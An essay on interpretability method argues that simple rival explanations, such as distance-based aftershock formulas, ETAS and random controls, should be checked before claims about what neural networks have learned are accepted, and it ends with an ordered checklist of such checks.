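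In *Stand Up for Best Practices*, Rajiv Shah (2019) also concluded that information had leaked between the training and test sets, as the network's AUC was much higher on the test set. The higher score alone doesn't prove a leak, because the test earthquakes may have been easier to predict. *Nature* declined to correct the paper on the grounds that DeVries and colleagues were mainly using machine learning to gain insight into the natural world. That is a weak defence, since the insight was supposed to come from how well the network predicted.

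### The argument in premises

The general argument for checking simple explanations first can be written in four steps:

1. A simple model reproduces the evidence offered for a claim of deeper structure.
2. Evidence that a simple model reproduces does not favour that claim over the simple explanation.
3. A claim of deeper structure needs evidence that favours it.
4. So researchers should check the simple model first.

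The first step is a matter of fact and has to be established case by case. The second follows from the usual rule for weighing evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | deeper claim) / P(evidence | simple explanation)

If both explanations lead us to expect an AUC of 0.85, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so the tie doesn't favor the simple explanation either. If stress does trigger aftershocks, a formula based on distance should still do well, because stress changes weaken with distance. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, uses Occam's razor to argue that the simplest of several equally good models is likely correct. That may be a sensible starting assumption, but it needs support from something other than the equal scores.

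The third step is hard to reject, because without it anyone could describe a network in whatever elaborate terms they liked, as long as the network performed well.

The first three steps imply only that researchers should check the simple model before they accept the deeper claim. The conclusion that they should check it first also assumes that the check takes little effort. If it takes a day and could save 100 days of work, it's worth doing whenever it has more than a 1% chance of succeeding. A logistic regression on one number easily meets that standard. Retraining a large language model on shuffled labels may not, and then it could be reasonable to study the original model first and run the control only if something interesting turns up.

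People often skip even the easy checks. Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 papers on predicting earthquakes with neural networks, and only 47% of them compared the network with any baseline. Most of those baselines were other machine learning methods, which may have been tuned less than the network.

### Applying it to the world, the network and the tool

The case for checking simple explanations first is strongest for claims about the world, because the evidence for them is usually the network's score, which the simple model matches. Evidence that a particular stress quantity controls aftershocks has to come from something else, such as a physical experiment or aftershocks that the stress quantity predicts correctly and the distance formula doesn't.

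For claims about the network, the simple model has to reproduce different evidence. If the claim is that the network computes something close to A, the evidence is the 98% match between A and the network's output, not the AUC. A rival explanation is then another quantity that matches the output equally well, and the original paper contains two. If the 98% is a squared correlation, any two of the three quantities must have a correlation of at least 0.96, so the match can't show which of them the network computes.

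The inputs alone rule out some explanations of what the network computes. Suppose the stress at one point rises by 1 in two perpendicular directions, while at another point it rises by 1 in the first direction and falls by 1 in the second, with no other changes. The maximum shear stress changes by 0.5 at the first point and by 1 at the second. But the absolute values are the same at both points, so the network receives identical inputs and must give identical outputs. It therefore can't be computing either the maximum shear stress or the von Mises criterion exactly. A is 2 at both points, so it remains possible, but the network may instead compute something that correlates with A, such as a rough measure of distance. Testing this would require changing the inputs while keeping A fixed.

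A logistic regression that matches a network's score doesn't reproduce evidence from experiments on the network's internal signals. When a claim about the network's internal steps is based on such evidence, the argument's first premise is false, so the argument doesn't apply.

For claims about an interpretability tool, the simple baseline is often a random control or a simpler tool. Matching a network's output to known quantities is itself an interpretability method, and DeVries and colleagues' result would be better evidence for it if the same procedure failed on networks that had learned something else. Any output that decreases with distance from the fault would probably match all three quantities fairly well. Results from SAEs with frozen random parts give the same reason to doubt several standard measures of SAE quality.

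### When equal scores hide a difference

The second premise holds if "evidence" means everything in the data. It fails when people replace the data with a single number. Two models can have the same AUC on data that clearly favour one of them, and aftershocks are an unusually good example.

Khawaja, Maleki Asayesh and colleagues simulated aftershocks that followed the Coulomb criterion in *Towards improving the spatial testability of aftershock forecast models* (2023), so they knew the true model. They compared it with a model in which aftershocks become rarer with distance in every direction. When every simulated aftershock fell where the Coulomb stress had risen, the true model had a slightly higher AUC. Some real aftershocks occur where stress has fallen, so they moved a few of the simulated ones, out of up to 500, into such areas. With only three aftershocks there, the two models' AUCs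 began to overlap, and the distance model could score higher than the true one.

The simulated data still contained strong evidence for the true model. Suppose stress had fallen in half of the area around a fault and ten aftershocks all occurred in the other half. This would be expected if aftershocks followed the Coulomb criterion, but if location depended only on distance, the chance would be about 1 in 1,024, the same as ten heads in a row. Ten aftershocks could therefore favour the deeper explanation by about a thousand to one, even though a simple model came close to it on the usual score.

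AUC misses this partly because most cells are empty. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cells contain aftershocks and a model finds 80 of them. If its false alarms increase from 200 to 700, the share of empty cells it wrongly marks rises from 2% to 7%, which has little effect on the AUC. But the share of its alarms that are correct drops from 29% to 10%. Khawaja and colleagues scored the models with two measures more sensitive to false alarms, and used larger cells far from the fault, where aftershocks are rare. With these changes, the true model was clearly ahead.

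But a better test may still not support the deeper explanation. Even with the improved cells, the distance model had an AUC of 0.77 on real aftershocks of the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, while the Coulomb criterion had 0.44. The distance model also did better for the 1992 Landers earthquake in California, although a more careful version of the Coulomb calculation came close. *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?* (Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues, 2021) tested how well different models predicted the number of aftershocks instead of just whether there were any. Simple stress quantities did better than both the Coulomb criterion and the formula based on distance and slip. Stress may therefore contain information that the original yes-or-no test couldn't show.

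The second premise therefore needs a qualification. A simple model must reproduce the details of the evidence that matter for the claim, and an equal overall score is only a first sign that it does.

### Replacing the network

When a two-parameter formula does as well as a network, there is little reason to keep explaining the network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes this a general rule for fields such as criminal justice and healthcare. She argues that developers should build models people can understand from the start, because building "black boxes" that nobody understands and then trying to explain them is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause serious harm.

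The case for checking simple explanations first is strong where a simple model is accurate enough. A simplified explanation that always agreed with the network could replace the network. One that sometimes disagrees is wrong about those cases, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is one of them. The aftershock formula doesn't have this problem because it makes the predictions itself.

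Rudin also proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule and adds that it would probably mean such decisions rarely, if ever, involved black boxes. That seems right, because proving that no such model exists is usually much harder than failing to find one. A weaker rule, requiring developers to conduct and document a serious search for an interpretable model, would be easier to apply and would have been enough to uncover the aftershock formula.

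Her position is about which model to use. But people already use networks that no simple model can replace, and some researchers study networks to understand how learning works. Building a separate interpretable model doesn't tell either group what the original network does.

### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin's rule would be impractical if accurate simple models were rare. The Rashomon set contains all the models that perform about equally well on a dataset. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) proves that under certain assumptions this set contains simpler models, so researchers can have grounds to expect one before they search for it.

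A rough calculation shows why the ratio matters. Suppose 100 of the models under consideration are simple, and they are as likely as the others to be accurate. If 1% of all models are in the Rashomon set, the chance that it contains at least one simple model is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 5% the chance is over 99%, and at 0.1% it is about 10%.

Real models aren't scattered at random, so a proof that a simple, accurate model exists needs conditions on how models are arranged. It is enough that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ, and that at least one accurate model has only accurate neighbours within δ. One of those neighbours must then be simple. The first condition fails for linear models of raw pixels, which do so badly on photographs that none can be close to an accurate network, however many accurate networks there are.

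In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) show that noisier datasets lead to larger Rashomon ratios because of how analysts usually train models. They see this as an important reason why simple models often do as well as black boxes on tabular data about loans, patients or criminal records. Their finding fits the earlier evidence that noisy measurements hide nonlinear patterns.

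They also explain why the models in the set tend to disagree more about individual cases as the labels become noisier. This disagreement makes the Rashomon argument awkward for anyone who wants to read a model as a description of the world. If many models perform equally well but disagree, a bank that needs a transparent rule can use a simple one, but that doesn't show that the world works the way the rule does. In the aftershock case, the tied models included three stress quantities, a formula with no stress in it and networks of several sizes. Explaining either a network or the simplest formula in detail would describe only one member of a large set.

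### Method minimalism

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a related rule in 2025, which it calls method minimalism. The team says researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or fitting a probe, and use complicated ones only when those fail. It also calls for objective tasks that show whether a method works. The team sees a strong bias in the field, including among its own members, toward intellectually satisfying techniques.

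Its main example is the team's own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. For a long time, the team judged progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct a network's activations with few active latents. SAEs improved on this measure, but it was unclear how much error was acceptable for any given purpose, so nobody knew how to interpret the improvement. The team learned more from testing a prediction that could fail. If SAEs find meaningful concepts, a classifier built on a few of their latents should generalize better to unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Like Peng and colleagues, the team now sees discovery as the main use of SAEs, and it recommends simpler methods when the target concept is already known.

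Critics fear that understanding will come to mean a good score on a task. One argues that early AI researchers wanted to understand thinking, but the rise of deep learning put that aim on hold in favour of results that were easier to measure. Critics also doubt that anyone could have justified the most important discoveries in advance. Newton, for example, could hardly have said what mechanics would be good for before he had worked it out.

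The team accepts part of this. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but agree that some people should do it. They also warn that a method can do well on a task without achieving the goal behind it, as a lie detector would if it only caught models that openly announced their lies. They answer the main objection by arguing that a task can test understanding, since a researcher who thinks they know how a network works can predict something surprising that it will do, and then check.

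This reply is convincing for finished claims, because an explanation that predicts nothing beyond what a simpler one does is hard to tell apart from a story. It is less convincing for choosing what to work on, because a researcher may need months of open-ended study before having any explanation to test. The aftershock dispute also shows how much the result of the comparison depends on the task. Stress and distance were equally good explanations by AUC, and a team that trusted this score would have dropped the subject too early.

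Method minimalism is also easy to confuse with the argument about explanations. It recommends the simplest method that works for a task, but that method may not explain anything. For example, averaging a few activations can be the best way to detect a concept in a language model, but it doesn't explain how the model came to represent that concept.

### What counts as simple

A critic might object that this argument doesn't define "simple". Counting parameters doesn't work as a general definition. The rule "answer yes if sin(ax) is positive" has only one parameter, a. Yet for any list of yes and no answers at the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, however long, some value of a will reproduce the list. A parameter count also leaves out the work of calculating the inputs. The two-parameter aftershock formula needs A, and calculating A requires reconstructing how the fault slipped and using a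 theory of how rock deforms. Mignan and Broccardo prefer distance and slip partly because these inputs involve fewer assumptions about the rock.

A rival explanation is simple enough if it lacks the structure that the claim is about, so the argument doesn't need a general definition of simplicity. If someone claims that a network has learned an interaction between two genes, the right rival is a model without interactions, even if it has thousands of parameters. If the claim is that training taught a language model grammar, the rival can be the same model with random weights, which is untrained but just as large. If the claim is about word order, the rival is a bag-of-words model, which ignores order. In each case, if the rival succeeds, the evidence doesn't require the structure in question.

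Showing that a network's score doesn't require interactions doesn't rule out that it requires some other nonlinear pattern. A rival explanation found by trying hundreds of formulas is also more likely to match the evidence by luck, so researchers should test it on new data before counting it against the original explanation.

### Models with no simple rival

A more serious objection is that the argument applies only where it is least needed. The systems people most want to understand can write programs and hold conversations, and no weighted sum can do either.

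The argument gives no reason to doubt that such a system contains deeper structure, but researchers rarely claim to explain everything a model can do. They claim that it represents a certain concept, or that a certain component performs a certain step, and they offer limited evidence. A simple account may well reproduce that evidence even if nothing simple can reproduce the model. For example, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did no better on a trained language model than on random copies of it. If no simple account reproduces the evidence, the claim has passed a real test, although other complex explanations may pass it too.

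Recent work on earthquakes gives an example of a deep network beating a simple model. Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, trained a network named QuakeGen to map future aftershocks from the earthquakes before a main shock and the aftershocks in the first 1.6 hours after it. On 80 earthquakes from 2024 and 2025, QuakeGen placed aftershocks more accurately than the US Geological Survey's forecasting model, which spreads them in a circle. After the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan, the aftershocks stretched about 150 km along a fault. QuakeGen reproduced this shape, which a circular formula can't do.

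The circular formula is a weak baseline. A stronger one is ETAS, a standard statistical model in which every earthquake can trigger its own aftershocks. Each early aftershock adds a circle to the forecast, and together the circles trace the fault. On eight sequences in southern California, QuakeGen did about as well as versions of ETAS tuned to each region, which is impressive because Zhu hadn't trained it on that catalogue. But ETAS, a much simpler model, can also trace a fault from early aftershocks, so the shape of QuakeGen's forecasts isn't enough to show that it has learned anything more about faults. ETAS has been hard to beat in general. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, 2024) found that none of five neural models outperformed it.

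A simple model can also show researchers where to look for a deeper explanation. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a network the output of ETAS as an input, so that it could learn what ETAS misses. On an Italian sequence, the combination predicted the timing of earthquakes better than either ETAS or a purely neural model. It didn't consistently improve predictions of their magnitudes, for which a standard formula from the 1940s was already about as good. Researchers who want to interpret this network should therefore start with timing, where it improves on the formulas.

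### An order of checks

For a new interpretability claim, these considerations suggest the following order, as long as each check is cheaper than the work it might save:

1. State whether the claim is about the world, the network or the tool, and list the evidence for it.
2. Check what the inputs allow. A network that receives only absolute values can't use signs.
3. Choose a rival that lacks the claimed structure, and give it as much tuning as the original. Include the best simple method already published, along with a trivial predictor or a random control.
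4. Compare the rival with the evidence itself, case by case, and not only with an overall score.
5. If the rival reproduces the evidence, find a situation in which the two explanations predict different results, and test that. Until then, report the deeper claim as a hypothesis.
6. If the rival falls short, study the cases it gets wrong.
7. For a claim about how a network works, change the internal signal in question and see whether the output changes as predicted, even if no simple rival has been found.
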